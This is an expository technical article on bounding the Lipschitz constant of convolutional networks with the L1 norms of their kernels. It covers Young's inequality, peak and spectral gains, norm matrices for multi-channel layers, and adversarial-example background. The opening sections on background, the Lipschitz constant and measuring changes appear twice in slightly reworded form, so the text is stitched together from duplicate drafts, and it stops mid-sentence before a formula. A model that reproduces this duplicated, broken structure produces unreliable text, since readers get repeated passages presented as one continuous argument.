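# Lipschitz bounds for convolutional networks from the L1 norms of their filters

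## Background: sensitivity, norms and convolutions

A Lipschitz bound limits how far a function's output can move when its input moves by a given amount. For a neural network that labels images, it limits how much the scores for "cat", "lorry" and the other labels can change when somebody alters a photograph slightly. Convolutional networks, which slide small arrays of weights across an image, have a bound of this kind that is especially easy to compute from the weights alone. To compute it, we sum the absolute values of the weights in each array, multiply the sums from layer to layer, and add where branches of the network meet. It is harder to determine whether the resulting bound is small enough to be useful.

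The question became pressing in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the changes were barely visible. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these also misled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different pictures.

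### The constant and a bound on it

Write f for the network and x and y for two inputs. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures how large a difference is. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L that works, as defined in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018), and any larger number is a Lipschitz bound. For example, the function f(x) = 3x has the constant 3, and 10 is a correct but less informative bound. Unlike a bound alone, the constant guarantees that f multiplies the distance between some pair of inputs by that factor, or by a factor as close to it as one likes.

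People settle for bounds because the constant is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, when differences are measured in the L2 norm (defined below). A fast exact method would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to the other norms in common use. Exact computation remains possible for tiny networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides the input space into regions on which the network is linear and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. On one network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons, it had not finished after 12 hours.

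In the same paper, Splittgerber trained small networks to approximate the absolute value function, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Over 20 runs, the networks' exact Lipschitz constant averaged 1.15. The bound obtained by multiplying one factor per layer averaged 3.12, so it overstated their sensitivity by a factor of almost three.

So far x and y could be any inputs, which makes L a global constant. If both must lie in some region, such as the images within a small distance of one photograph, the smallest L that works there is the local Lipschitz constant. It never exceeds the global constant, and it can exist when the global one does not. For example, the slope of x² is unbounded over the real numbers, but between −1 and 1 its magnitude is at most 2. For a network trained on wine-quality data, Splittgerber computed a global constant of 4.23. Confining every input to between −0.1 and 0.1 lowered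 the constant to 3.32 and cut the computation time from six minutes to five seconds. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tighten their bounds by working out how steep each neuron's response can be for inputs in such a region.

The bound from L1 norms is global, so one calculation covers every possible image, but the bound doesn't get tighter around an image for which half of the network's neurons are inactive. Some architectures have no finite global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the example of standard self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind language models. A convolutional network made of the parts described below always has a finite global constant.

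### Measuring a change

How large a change is depends on the norm. For a list of numbers v₁, …, vₙ and a p of at least 1, the Lp norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value in the list. Suppose that somebody changes four pixels by 1, −5, 3 and 1 grey levels. The L1 norm of this change is 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10. The L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, is the square root of 1 + 25 + 9 + 1, that is, 6. The L-infinity norm is 5.

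Each norm suits a different kind of tampering. A limit on the L-infinity norm lets every pixel change slightly. A limit on the L1 norm restricts the total change across all pixels, so it best describes heavy damage to a few pixels, such as specks or scratches. The L2 norm lies between them. Changing a hundred pixels by 1 each gives the same L2 norm as changing a single pixel by 10.

The differences between the norms become large at the size of real images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1 and each changes by 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit scale, the change has an L-infinity norm of about 0.004, an L2 norm of about 1.5 and an L1 norm of about 590. If only one number changes, from 0 to 1, the change has size 1 in all three norms. The first change is therefore larger in the L2 norm, even though no one would notice it and the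 second produces a visible dot. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that neither L2 nor L-infinity is a perfect model of human perception, though each gives an explicit description of what an attacker may do.

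## Background: sensitivity, norms and convolutions

A Lipschitz bound limits how far the output of a function can move when its input moves by a given amount. For a neural network that labels images, it limits how much the scores for "cat", "lorry" and the other labels can change when somebody alters a photograph slightly. Convolutional networks, which slide small arrays of weights across an image, have a bound of this kind that is especially easy to compute. The calculation uses only the weights. It sums their absolute values in each array, multiplies these sums from layer to layer, and adds the results where branches of the network meet. It is harder to determine whether the resulting bound is small enough to be useful.

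The question became pressing in 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every image they tried, on all the networks they studied, and the changes were hardly visible. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Many of these also misled networks with a different number of layers, or networks trained on entirely different images.

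### The constant and a bound on it

Write f for the network and x and y for two inputs. The function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that, for every pair of inputs,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures how large a difference is. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) defines the Lipschitz constant of f as the smallest L that works. Any larger number is a Lipschitz bound. For example, f(x) = 3x has the constant 3, and 10 is a correct but less informative bound. For some pair of inputs, the distance between the outputs equals the constant times the distance between the inputs, or comes as close to that as one likes, but a bound alone does not guarantee that such a pair exists.

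People use bounds because the exact Lipschitz constant is hard to compute. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing it is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, when differences are measured by Euclidean distance. A fast exact method would therefore also give fast methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the other norms in common use. Exact computation is still possible for tiny networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides the input space into regions on which the network is linear and discards the regions that cannot contain the maximum. On one network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 neurons, the algorithm had not finished after 12 hours.

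In the same paper, Splittgerber trained small networks to imitate the absolute value function, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Over 20 runs, the networks' exact Lipschitz constant averaged 1.15. The bound obtained by multiplying one factor per layer averaged 3.12, which overstates the networks' sensitivity almost threefold.

So far x and y could be any inputs, which makes L a global constant. If both must lie in some region, such as the images within a small distance of one photograph, the smallest L that works there is the local Lipschitz constant. It never exceeds the global constant, and it can exist where no global one does. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit along the number line, but it never exceeds 2 between −1 and 1. For a network trained on wine-quality data, Splittgerber computed a global constant of 4.23 in six minutes. With every input confined between −0.1 and 0.1,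 the constant fell to 3.32 and took five seconds to compute. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, use such regions to tighten their bounds by working out how steep each neuron's response can be for inputs in the region.

The bound from L1 norms is global, so one calculation covers every image. However, the bound stays the same even around an image for which half of the network's neurons are inactive. Ordinary convolutional networks have a finite global Lipschitz constant, but some architectures do not. Standard self-attention, the central operation of the transformers behind language models, has none, according to Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*.

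### Measuring a change

How large a change is depends on the norm. For a list of numbers v₁, …, vₙ and a p of at least 1, the Lp norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and for p = ∞ it is the largest absolute value in the list. Suppose that somebody changes four pixels by 1, −5, 3 and 1 grey levels. The L1 norm of this change is 1 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 10. The L2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, is the square root of 1 + 25 + 9 + 1, that is, 6. The L-infinity norm is 5.

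Each norm suits a different kind of tampering. A limit on the L-infinity norm lets every pixel change slightly, as when a faint film covers the whole picture. A limit on the L1 norm restricts the total change across all pixels, so it best describes heavy damage to a few pixels, such as specks or scratches. The L2 norm lies between them. Changing a hundred pixels by 1 each gives the same L2 norm as changing a single pixel by 10.

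For images of realistic size, the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the same change can differ greatly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If these range from 0 to 1 and each changes by 1/255, one step on the usual 8-bit scale, the change has an L-infinity norm of about 0.004, an L2 norm of about 1.5 and an L1 norm of about 590. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 in all three cases. A change that hardly anyone would notice can therefore have a larger L2 norm than a coloured dot. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that neither L2 nor L-infinity is a perfect model of human perception, though each describes exactly what an attacker may do.

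The L1 norm can also measure weights. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take 1, −5, 3 and 1 again, this time as the weights, and let an attacker change each pixel by at most 0.1. To increase the score the most, the attacker raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the one with the negative weight. The score then rises by 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1, which is 0.1 times the L1 norm of the weights. In general, the worst L-infinity change of size ε moves the score by ε‖w‖₁, where w is the list of weights.

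Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples. If the average magnitude of the weights stays the same, their L1 norm grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. Random noise changes the score much less because its contributions tend to cancel. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst case, where none of the contributions cancel.

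### What a convolutional layer computes

A convolution computes a weighted sum of this kind at every position of a signal, with the same few weights each time. The array of weights is the kernel, or filter. For a signal f and a kernel k on a line of evenly spaced points, the value of the convolution at position n is

(f * k)(n) = Σₘ k(m) · f(n − m).

With the kernel (¼, ½, ¼), each output value is half the input value at that position plus a quarter of each neighbour. This blurs sharp steps, so 0, 0, 4, 4 within a longer signal becomes 0, 1, 3, 4. For an image, the sum runs over rows and columns. For a continuous signal, the sum becomes an integral, (f * k)(x) = ∫ k(t) f(x − t) dt, and the L1 norm of the kernel becomes the integral of |k|. Most deep-learning software skips the kernel reversal implied by "n − m", but this doesn't change the sum of absolute values.

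Real layers handle several signals, called channels, at once. A colour photograph has red, green and blue channels. A convolutional layer has a separate kernel for each pair of an input channel and an output channel. To produce one output channel, it convolves every input channel with the kernel for that pair, sums the results, and adds a constant called the bias. The first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, turns 3 channels into 96 and therefore has 288 kernels, each with 11 by 11 weights.

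An activation function follows the convolution and acts on each number separately. The most common is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Luo and colleagues list the constants of other activation functions: 1 for tanh, ¼ for the sigmoid, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The bound for a network that uses GELU therefore needs an extra factor of about 1.13 for each activation step.

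The bias drops out of the calculation. Write W for the linear part of the layer and b for the bias. Then

(Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y).

Only the linear part acts on the difference. The operator norm of W is the largest factor by which W can enlarge any vector, so it is the Lipschitz constant of this step. For L-infinity, the operator norm is the largest L1 norm among the rows of W, because the argument about the linear classifier applies to each output separately. For L2, it is the largest singular value of W, also called the spectral norm. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the operator norm is also an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole layer.

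The bias can still affect the true constant of a network, because it determines which inputs ReLU sets to 0. Consider the two-layer network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) with a scalar input x. If b = 0, the two terms cancel, so the output is always 0 and the Lipschitz constant is 0. For any other b, only one of the terms changes when x is between 0 and b, and the constant is 1. The product of the two layers' operator norms is 2 in both cases, for every Lp norm.

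### From one layer to a whole network

Szegedy and colleagues showed with adversarial examples that a small change in a network's input could become a large change in its output, and they wanted a simple way to measure and control this. A network applies its layers in sequence, so if the first layer enlarges any difference by at most L₁, the second by at most L₂, and so on, the whole network enlarges it by at most the product of these bounds. They therefore computed the spectral norm of each layer, using Fourier transforms for the convolutions. Scaman and Virmaux credit them with the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network.

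Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small Lipschitz bound rules out adversarial examples, at least within a certified radius, a distance that depends on both the bound and how far the winning label's score is ahead of the others. Adversarial examples need not exist when the bound is large, since the true constant may be much smaller. Szegedy and colleagues also suggested penalising large layer bounds during training.

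Their factors were spectral norms. Balan, Singh and Zou (2017) work out the calculation with L1 norms in full in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*. They use Young's convolution inequality, which implies that a convolution multiplies the size of a difference by at most the L1 norm of its kernel, in every Lp norm. They take a three-layer network whose branches split and merge, and follow a difference between two inputs along each branch to each output. They then call this approach "naïve" and recommend another, which uses Fourier transforms to treat the filters of a layer as a group. Xu and Sivaranjani use the same word for the product of layer norms in general. Both papers criticize the resulting bounds as too large, though the bounds are valid.

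The following sections use proofs and measurements to examine how much too large the bounds are. The proofs come first, for one kernel, for a real layer and for a whole network. They are followed by comparisons with networks whose Lipschitz constants are known, measurements on trained networks, training experiments, and guarantees against adversarial examples.

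## One convolution: the proof and how tight it is

Young's convolution inequality, after the English mathematician William Henry Young, limits the size of a convolution by the sizes of the signal and the kernel. In its general form it has three exponents, p, q and r, each at least 1 and possibly infinite. If

1/p + 1/q = 1 + 1/r,

then the Lr norm of f * k is at most the Lp norm of f times the Lq norm of k. With p = q = 2, for example, r has to be infinite. No value of the output can then exceed the L2 norm of the signal times the L2 norm of the kernel.

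In that example the signal and the output have different norms. Terence Tao, in *Lecture Notes 2 for 247A*, points out that convolutions raise the exponent. The condition above shows why: 1/q is at most 1, so 1/r is at most 1/p, and r is at least p. This is awkward for a network, in which the output of one convolution becomes the input of the next. The exponent would rise with every layer, and the change in the final output would come out in a different norm from the change in the image. Only q = 1 keeps the exponent where it is. Then r = p, and the inequality becomes

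‖f * k‖ₚ ≤ ‖k‖₁ · ‖f‖ₚ.

The L1 bound for networks uses only this case, which is also the easiest to prove. *Near-extremizers of Young's inequality for discrete groups* (Charalambides and Christ, 2011) reviews a proof that starts from this case and uses Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on sums of products, to extend the result to the other exponents.

### The proof

Write τₘf for the signal f shifted by m places, so that its value at position n is f(n − m). The definition of convolution then reads

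f * k = Σₘ k(m) · τₘf.

A convolution is a sum of shifted copies of the signal, each multiplied by one weight of the kernel. For example, if the kernel is (1, 1, −1), with its weights at positions 0, 1 and 2, and the signal is (2, 5) and zero elsewhere, the three copies are (2, 5, 0, 0), (0, 2, 5, 0) and (0, 0, −2, −5). The third copy is negative because the last weight is −1. The copies add up to (2, 7, 3, −5).

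A shift moves the values of a signal without altering them, so ‖τₘf‖ₚ = ‖f‖ₚ. The triangle inequality does the rest: the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. Therefore

‖f * k‖ₚ ≤ Σₘ |k(m)| · ‖τₘf‖ₚ = ‖k‖₁ · ‖f‖ₚ.

Replacing f with the difference between two inputs shows that the L1 norm of the kernel is a Lipschitz bound for the convolution. For continuous signals, the sum over shifts becomes an integral, and the same argument works with the integral form of the triangle inequality (Minkowski's inequality).

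The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the fact that shifting an input doesn't change its norm, so the factor ‖k‖₁ is valid for every Lp norm with p ≥ 1. It is also valid for many other norms with these properties, such as the largest sum of absolute values over any ten adjacent pixels.

For p below 1, the triangle inequality fails, and so does the bound. For example, when p = ½, convolving a single 1 with the kernel (½, ½), whose L1 norm is 1, gives the output (½, ½). The norm formula gives 1 for the input and (√½ + √½)² = 2 for the output. For non-negative signals and kernels, Young's inequality reverses when the exponents are at most 1. Barthe's *Optimal Young's inequality and its converse* proves both directions with one argument.

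### Peak gain: the exact value for p = ∞ and p = 1

Signal-processing engineers knew about the L1 norm of a filter long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They call the kernel the impulse response because it is the output when the input is a single 1 among zeros. The peak gain of a filter is the largest possible ratio of peak output to peak input, or its L-infinity operator norm. *Norms of Systems* (Boyd and Barratt, 1991) shows that the peak gain equals the L1 norm of the impulse response. The proof constructs the worst input, as control engineers have done since at least 1959.

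For the kernel (1, 1, −1), the output at position n is

f(n) + f(n − 1) − f(n − 2).

Suppose that no input value exceeds 1 in magnitude. As with a linear classifier, the output at n is largest when the input matches the signs of the weights, which here means f(n) = 1, f(n − 1) = 1 and f(n − 2) = −1. That output is 3, the L1 norm of the kernel. For any kernel, copying its signs in reverse order gives an input whose output reaches the L1 norm, so the bound from Young's inequality is the exact operator norm for p = ∞.

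The bound is also exact for p = 1. A signal that is 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere attains it, because the signal's L1 norm is 1 and the output is a copy of the kernel, with L1 norm ‖k‖₁. If the kernel has no negative weights, every non-negative signal f also attains the bound. As Tao notes, the L1 norm of f * k then equals ‖f‖₁ · ‖k‖₁, because no terms cancel.

The matrix of the convolution gives another way to see both results. Its operator norm is the largest L1 norm of a row for p = ∞ and of a column for p = 1. On an unbounded grid, every row and column contains the same weights. Real images have edges, but *Controlling the Complexity and Lipschitz Constant Improves Polynomial Nets* (Zhu, Latorre and colleagues, 2022) proves that the value for p = ∞ stays the same with zero padding, as long as the kernel fits inside the image at some position.

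Boyd and Barratt also describe how to calculate the peak gain from a filter's response to a step, which in an image is a sharp edge. The peak gain is the total size of all the rises and falls in the output. If the input jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the kernel (1, 1, −1) produces 1, 2, 1, 1 and so on. The output rises from 0 to 1, rises to 2 and falls back to 1, so the peak gain is 3.

In control engineering, the L1 norm can take some work to compute because many systems have an infinitely long impulse response. In *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems*, Balakrishnan and Boyd (1992) sum the first N absolute values and derive upper and lower bounds on the remainder. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, so its L1 norm is the sum of nine absolute values.

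### The exact value for p = 2

For p = 2 the operator norm can be smaller than the L1 norm. To find it, consider a wave of frequency ω, with the value e^(iωn) at position n. Complex numbers are convenient here because shifting the wave by m places just multiplies it by e^(−iωm). Adding the shifted copies therefore multiplies the whole wave by one number,

k̂(ω) = Σₘ k(m) · e^(−iωm),

which is the Fourier transform of the kernel at that frequency.

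Every signal with a finite L2 norm is a mixture of such waves. By Plancherel's identity, the squared L2 norm of the signal is the average of |f̂(ω)|² over all frequencies. A convolution multiplies each f̂(ω) by k̂(ω), so it can multiply the L2 norm by at most the peak value of |k̂(ω)|. *Parseval Convolution Operators and Neural Networks* (Unser and Ducotterd, 2024) proves that this value is exactly the convolution's operator norm, also called its spectral norm. If an input's frequencies all lie close enough to a frequency where |k̂(ω)| peaks, the convolution multiplies its norm by a factor as close to the peak value as we like.

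The factors e^(−iωm) have magnitude 1, so the triangle inequality gives |k̂(ω)| ≤ ‖k‖₁ at every frequency. The two sides are equal if all the terms k(m) · e^(−iωm) point in the same direction in the complex plane. For a kernel with no negative weights, this happens at ω = 0, where the wave is constant and k̂(0) is the sum of the weights. If the signs of the weights alternate, it happens at ω = π, where the wave is 1, −1, 1, −1, …. For example, the kernel (1, −2, 1) turns that wave into a wave of amplitude 4, which is also the kernel's L1 norm.

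If a one-dimensional kernel has no zeros between its weights, the convolution's L2 operator norm equals the kernel's L1 norm only when the weights all have the same sign or alternate in sign. This is because neighbouring terms of the frequency response can have the same direction in the complex plane only if e^(−iω) is 1 or −1, so ω must be 0 or π. Zeros allow other patterns, such as the simple edge detector (1, 0, −1), which has an L1 norm of 2 and a frequency response of magnitude 2 at ω = π/2.

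The kernel (1, 1, −1) has neither pattern. Multiplying its Fourier transform by the complex conjugate gives

|k̂(ω)|² = 3 − 2 cos 2ω,

which is largest at ω = π/2, where it equals 5. The spectral norm is √5, or about 2.24, and the L1 norm of 3 overstates it by 34 per cent.

A signal of that frequency shows where the difference comes from. Let the input repeat the values 1, 1, −1, −1. The output then repeats 1, 3, −1, −3. It does reach 3, but only at every other position, because a signal whose signs match the kernel at one position cannot match it at the next. The L-infinity norm depends on the largest value alone, so one match is enough. The L2 norm depends on all positions: the average square is 1 for the input and (1 + 9 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5 for the output, hence the factor √5. (An endless signal has no finite L2 norm, but the ratio for a long stretch of this one approaches √5 as the stretch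 grows.)

The proof of Young's inequality leads to the same conclusion without Fourier transforms. Charalambides and Christ show that, for p strictly between 1 and infinity, the triangle inequality is close to an equality only if the terms that make up nearly all of the total norm are close to positive multiples of the sum. For the filter (1, 1, −1), a factor near 3 would therefore require the signal, its copy shifted by one place and the negative of its copy shifted by two to be nearly the same. But if one shift hardly changes the signal, two shifts hardly change it either, so the third term nearly cancels the first. The true factor is therefore below 3 for all these p.

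The table below compares the two norms for a few small kernels. The Sobel kernel, an edge detector, has weights (1, 2, 1) in one direction and (1, 0, −1) in the other. The last row uses (1, 1, −1) in both directions, so each norm is the square of its value for the one-dimensional kernel (1, 1, −1).

| Kernel | L1 norm | Spectral norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (¼, ½, ¼) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
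| Sobel, 3×3 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| (1, 1, −1) | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| 3×3 with −8 in the centre and 1 elsewhere | 16 | 12 | 1.33 |
| 3×3 product of (1, 1, −1) with itself | 9 | 5 | 1.80 |

The spectral norm of a filter isn't automatically more useful for being the smaller number, because it bounds changes measured in a different norm. Engineers call it the RMS gain, after the root mean square of a signal. Boyd and Barratt describe an amplifier circuit with an RMS gain of 1 and construct an input within the permitted range that still overloads it, because the circuit's peak gain is greater than 1. For the same reason, *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers* (Pearson and Boyd, 1987) treats a small peak gain as a design goal of its own. In a neural network, the kernel (1, 1, −1) has a spectral norm of √5, but a change of at most 1 per pixel can change an output value by up to 3.

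### How large the gap can be

*Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems* (Boyd and Doyle, 1987) proves that the peak gain is at most 2d + 1 times the peak of the frequency response, where d is the dimension of the system, roughly how many numbers it has to store between steps. A one-dimensional kernel with n weights has to store the previous n − 1 inputs, so d = n − 1 and the factor is 2n − 1, or 5 for three weights. For finite kernels, a short argument gives a much smaller factor.

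Suppose that the kernel has n weights, and let the input again be a single 1. The L2 norm of the input is 1 and that of the output is ‖k‖₂, so the spectral norm is at least ‖k‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of n absolute values is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. Together,

‖k‖₁ ≤ √n · ‖k‖₂ ≤ √n · (spectral norm).

The L1 norm of a filter with three weights is at most √3, or about 1.73, times its spectral norm. For (1, 1, −1) the ratio is 1.34, well below that limit. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, so its L1 norm is at most three times its spectral norm. For the 11×11 kernels in the first layer of AlexNet, the limit is 11 times.

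No kernel with two or more non-zero weights reaches the limit of √n. Equality would require |k̂(ω)| to be the same at every frequency, but the product of the first and last weights contributes a cosine to |k̂(ω)|² that no other pair of weights can cancel. Still, the worst ratio grows in proportion to √n, as the following construction shows. It begins with two kernels a and b that both consist of a single 1, and each step replaces them with two kernels of twice the length: a followed by b, and a followed by −b. This gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), then (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, 1), and so on. Each step doubles |â(ω)|² + |b̂(ω)|², so at length n this sum equals 2n at every frequency, and neither spectral norm can exceed √(2n). The L1 norm of each kernel is n, so the ratio is at least √(n/2), which for 16 weights is 2.8, against a limit of 4.

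For kernels of infinite length, there is no limit to how far the L1 norm can exceed the spectral norm. Unser and Ducotterd give the example of an ideal low-pass filter, which removes all frequencies above a cutoff and leaves the rest unchanged. Its spectral norm is 1, but its weights decay so slowly that the sum of their absolute values is infinite. Tao describes this as a general weakness of bounds that use only the absolute values of the weights, which can be sharp when the weights do not oscillate but are usually inefficient when they do.

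### Values of p in between

For other values of p there is usually no simple formula for the operator norm, but the values at 2 and infinity limit it. The tool is the Riesz–Thorin theorem, which Tao restates as follows for a linear operator: the logarithm of the operator norm is a convex function of 1/p. A graph of this logarithm therefore never rises above the straight line between two of its points. On the line from p = 2 to p = ∞, this gives

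Lp operator norm ≤ (spectral norm)^(2/p) · ‖k‖₁^(1 − 2/p).

At p = 4 both exponents are ½. For the kernel (1, 1, −1) the bound is then √(3√5), or about 2.59, which is lower than the L1 norm of 3. At p = 10 the bound is about 2.83, close to the L1 norm.

The repeating signal 1, 1, −1, −1 shows how tight the upper bound of 2.59 is at p = 4. The fourth powers of the input values average 1, and those of the output values 1, 3, −1, −3 average 41. The fourth root of 41 is about 2.53, so the exact operator norm lies between 2.53 and 2.59.

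For p below 2, we can replace p by its conjugate exponent p′, where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. By duality, the operator norm of a matrix for p equals that of its transpose for p′. Transposing the matrix of a convolution reverses the order of the kernel's weights, which does not change any operator norm. The kernel therefore has the same operator norm for p and p′, for example at 4/3 and 4. Since ½ is midway between 1/p and 1/p′, convexity also implies that the operator norm is never smaller than it is at p = 2.

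For every p, the convolution's exact Lipschitz constant in the Lp norm therefore lies between the kernel's spectral norm and its L1 norm. When these two norms are equal, as they are for blurs, for (1, −2, 1) and for the Sobel kernel, the L1 norm is the exact constant for every p. For any 3×3 kernel, the L1 norm is less than three times the exact constant. These results apply to a single kernel with one input channel and one output channel. A layer with several channels combines many kernels, and the L1 bound can be looser there.

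### Why the sharp constants do not help

Young's inequality has a well-known improvement, which might seem to offer a smaller bound. For continuous signals, Brascamp and Lieb (1976), in *Best constants in Young's inequality, its converse, and its generalization*, determined the smallest constant by which one can multiply the right-hand side, and William Beckner found it at about the same time. Barthe writes it with the function

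C(t) = √( t^(1/t) / t′^(1/t′) ), where 1/t + 1/t′ = 1.

In one dimension the constant is C(p) · C(q) / C(r), and in N dimensions it is the Nth power of this. With p = q = 4/3 and r = 2, it is about 0.88 in one dimension and 0.77 in two. Suitable Gaussian signals and kernels attain it.

For q = 1 the conjugate exponent is infinite, and t′^(1/t′) tends to 1 as t′ grows, so C(1) = 1. Since r = p, the other two factors cancel, and the constant is 1. The constant can't be smaller, because a blur has weights that add up to 1 and leaves a very broad, smooth signal almost unchanged.

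Pixels lie on a grid, and Charalambides and Christ note that the best constant in Young's inequality on a grid is 1 for all exponents, since a signal and a kernel with one non-zero value each already give equality. That constant has to hold for all kernels at once. A particular kernel can have a smaller L2 bound, which we can find by computing its Fourier transform. For (1, 1, −1), the signs of the weights reduce the bound from 3 to √5.

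## A real convolutional layer: channels, stride, padding and pooling

To bound the Lipschitz constant of a layer with several channels, we arrange the L1 norms of its kernels in a table called the norm matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the L1 norm of the kernel kᵢⱼ, which connects input channel j to output channel i. The norm matrix of AlexNet's first layer has 96 rows and 3 columns.

The following small layer has two input channels, two output channels and one-dimensional kernels with three weights.

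| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | (1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| To output 2 | (1, 0, −1) | (0, 2, 0) |

The sums of absolute values form the norm matrix N = [[3, 1], [2, 2]].

### From the norm matrix to a bound

Let x be the difference between two inputs and y the resulting difference between the outputs. Each output channel is a sum of convolutions, so Young's inequality and the triangle inequality give

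‖yᵢ‖ₚ ≤ Σⱼ Nᵢⱼ · ‖xⱼ‖ₚ.

The norm of each output channel is at most the corresponding entry of N times the vector of input channel norms. The Lp norm of a signal with several channels is the Lp norm of the vector of its channels' Lp norms. So, for every p, the layer enlarges the difference between two inputs by at most a factor equal to the Lp operator norm of N.

For p = ∞, this is the largest row sum. Both rows in the example add up to 4, so if no input value changes by more than 1, no output value changes by more than 4. For p = 1, it is the largest column sum, which is 5. A change in the first input channel can be multiplied by up to 3 in the first output channel and by up to 2 in the second, and the L1 norm adds the two.

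Both values are exact. For p = ∞, we choose one output value and give each input pixel that contributes to it the sign of its weight, as with a single kernel. Each channel has its own pixels, so we can match the signs in all channels at once. For p = 1, we put a single 1 in the channel with the largest column sum, and the output then consists of one copy of each kernel in that column. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2021) derives the same two formulas from the matrix of the layer, assuming that the image wraps around at its edges, so that every weight of a kernel appears exactly once in each row and column of that kernel's block.

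### The L2 norm of a layer

For p = 2 the bound is the spectral norm of N, about 4.13 in the example. The Schur test gives a simpler bound, the square root of the product of the largest row sum and the largest column sum, here √(4 · 5), or about 4.47. It follows from the Riesz–Thorin theorem, because 1/p is ½ at p = 2, midway between its values at p = ∞ and p = 1. The Schur bound is never smaller than the spectral norm of N.

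Neither number is exact. To find the layer's true spectral norm, we replace each kernel by its Fourier transform at a frequency ω. This gives one small matrix per frequency, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. *LEAN* (Schoonhoven, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2020) uses this theorem, taken from Sedghi, Gupta and Long, to decide which convolutions can be removed from a network. In the example, the largest norm is about 3.66, at ω = π/2. The norm matrix gives a larger value because it ignores the signs of the weights, and so misses any cancellation within a kernel or between channels.

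The exact L2 calculation is slow for large layers. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, timed 100 computations for a layer with 3×3 kernels, 256 input channels and 512 output channels. The L1 and L-infinity norms each took about 0.01 seconds. The L2 norm took 59 seconds with the power method and 490 seconds with Fourier transforms.

The power method starts from a random input and repeatedly applies the layer and its transpose until the input converges to the pattern the layer enlarges most. It accounts for stride and padding automatically. However, Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in an earlier version of *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that stopping early always gives an underestimate. An unfinished run therefore does not give a Lipschitz bound, while the Schur test always does.

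Another popular shortcut, which is to put all the weights for each output channel in one row of a matrix and compute that matrix's spectral norm, also fails to give a bound. In the example it gives 3.02, less than the exact 3.66, although Gouk and colleagues describe it as a loose upper bound. It doesn't account for each input value entering several outputs. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Robustness in Classification Using Optimal Transport with Hinge Regularization*, correct this by multiplying the norm by k for k×k kernels. For one-dimensional kernels with three weights the factor is √3, which gives a valid bound of 5.23. They also propose a smaller factor based on an average over pixels, but note that it doesn't give a strict bound.

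### Adding over positions instead

The norm matrix first adds up the weights within each kernel and then combines the channels. We can also do this in the opposite order. For each position m in the kernel, collect the weights at that position into a matrix Aₘ that mixes the channels. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Approximation and Non-parametric Estimation of ResNet-type Convolutional Neural Networks*, use such matrices to define their layers. The layer is then a sum of shifted inputs, each multiplied by one matrix, and the proof for a single kernel carries over:

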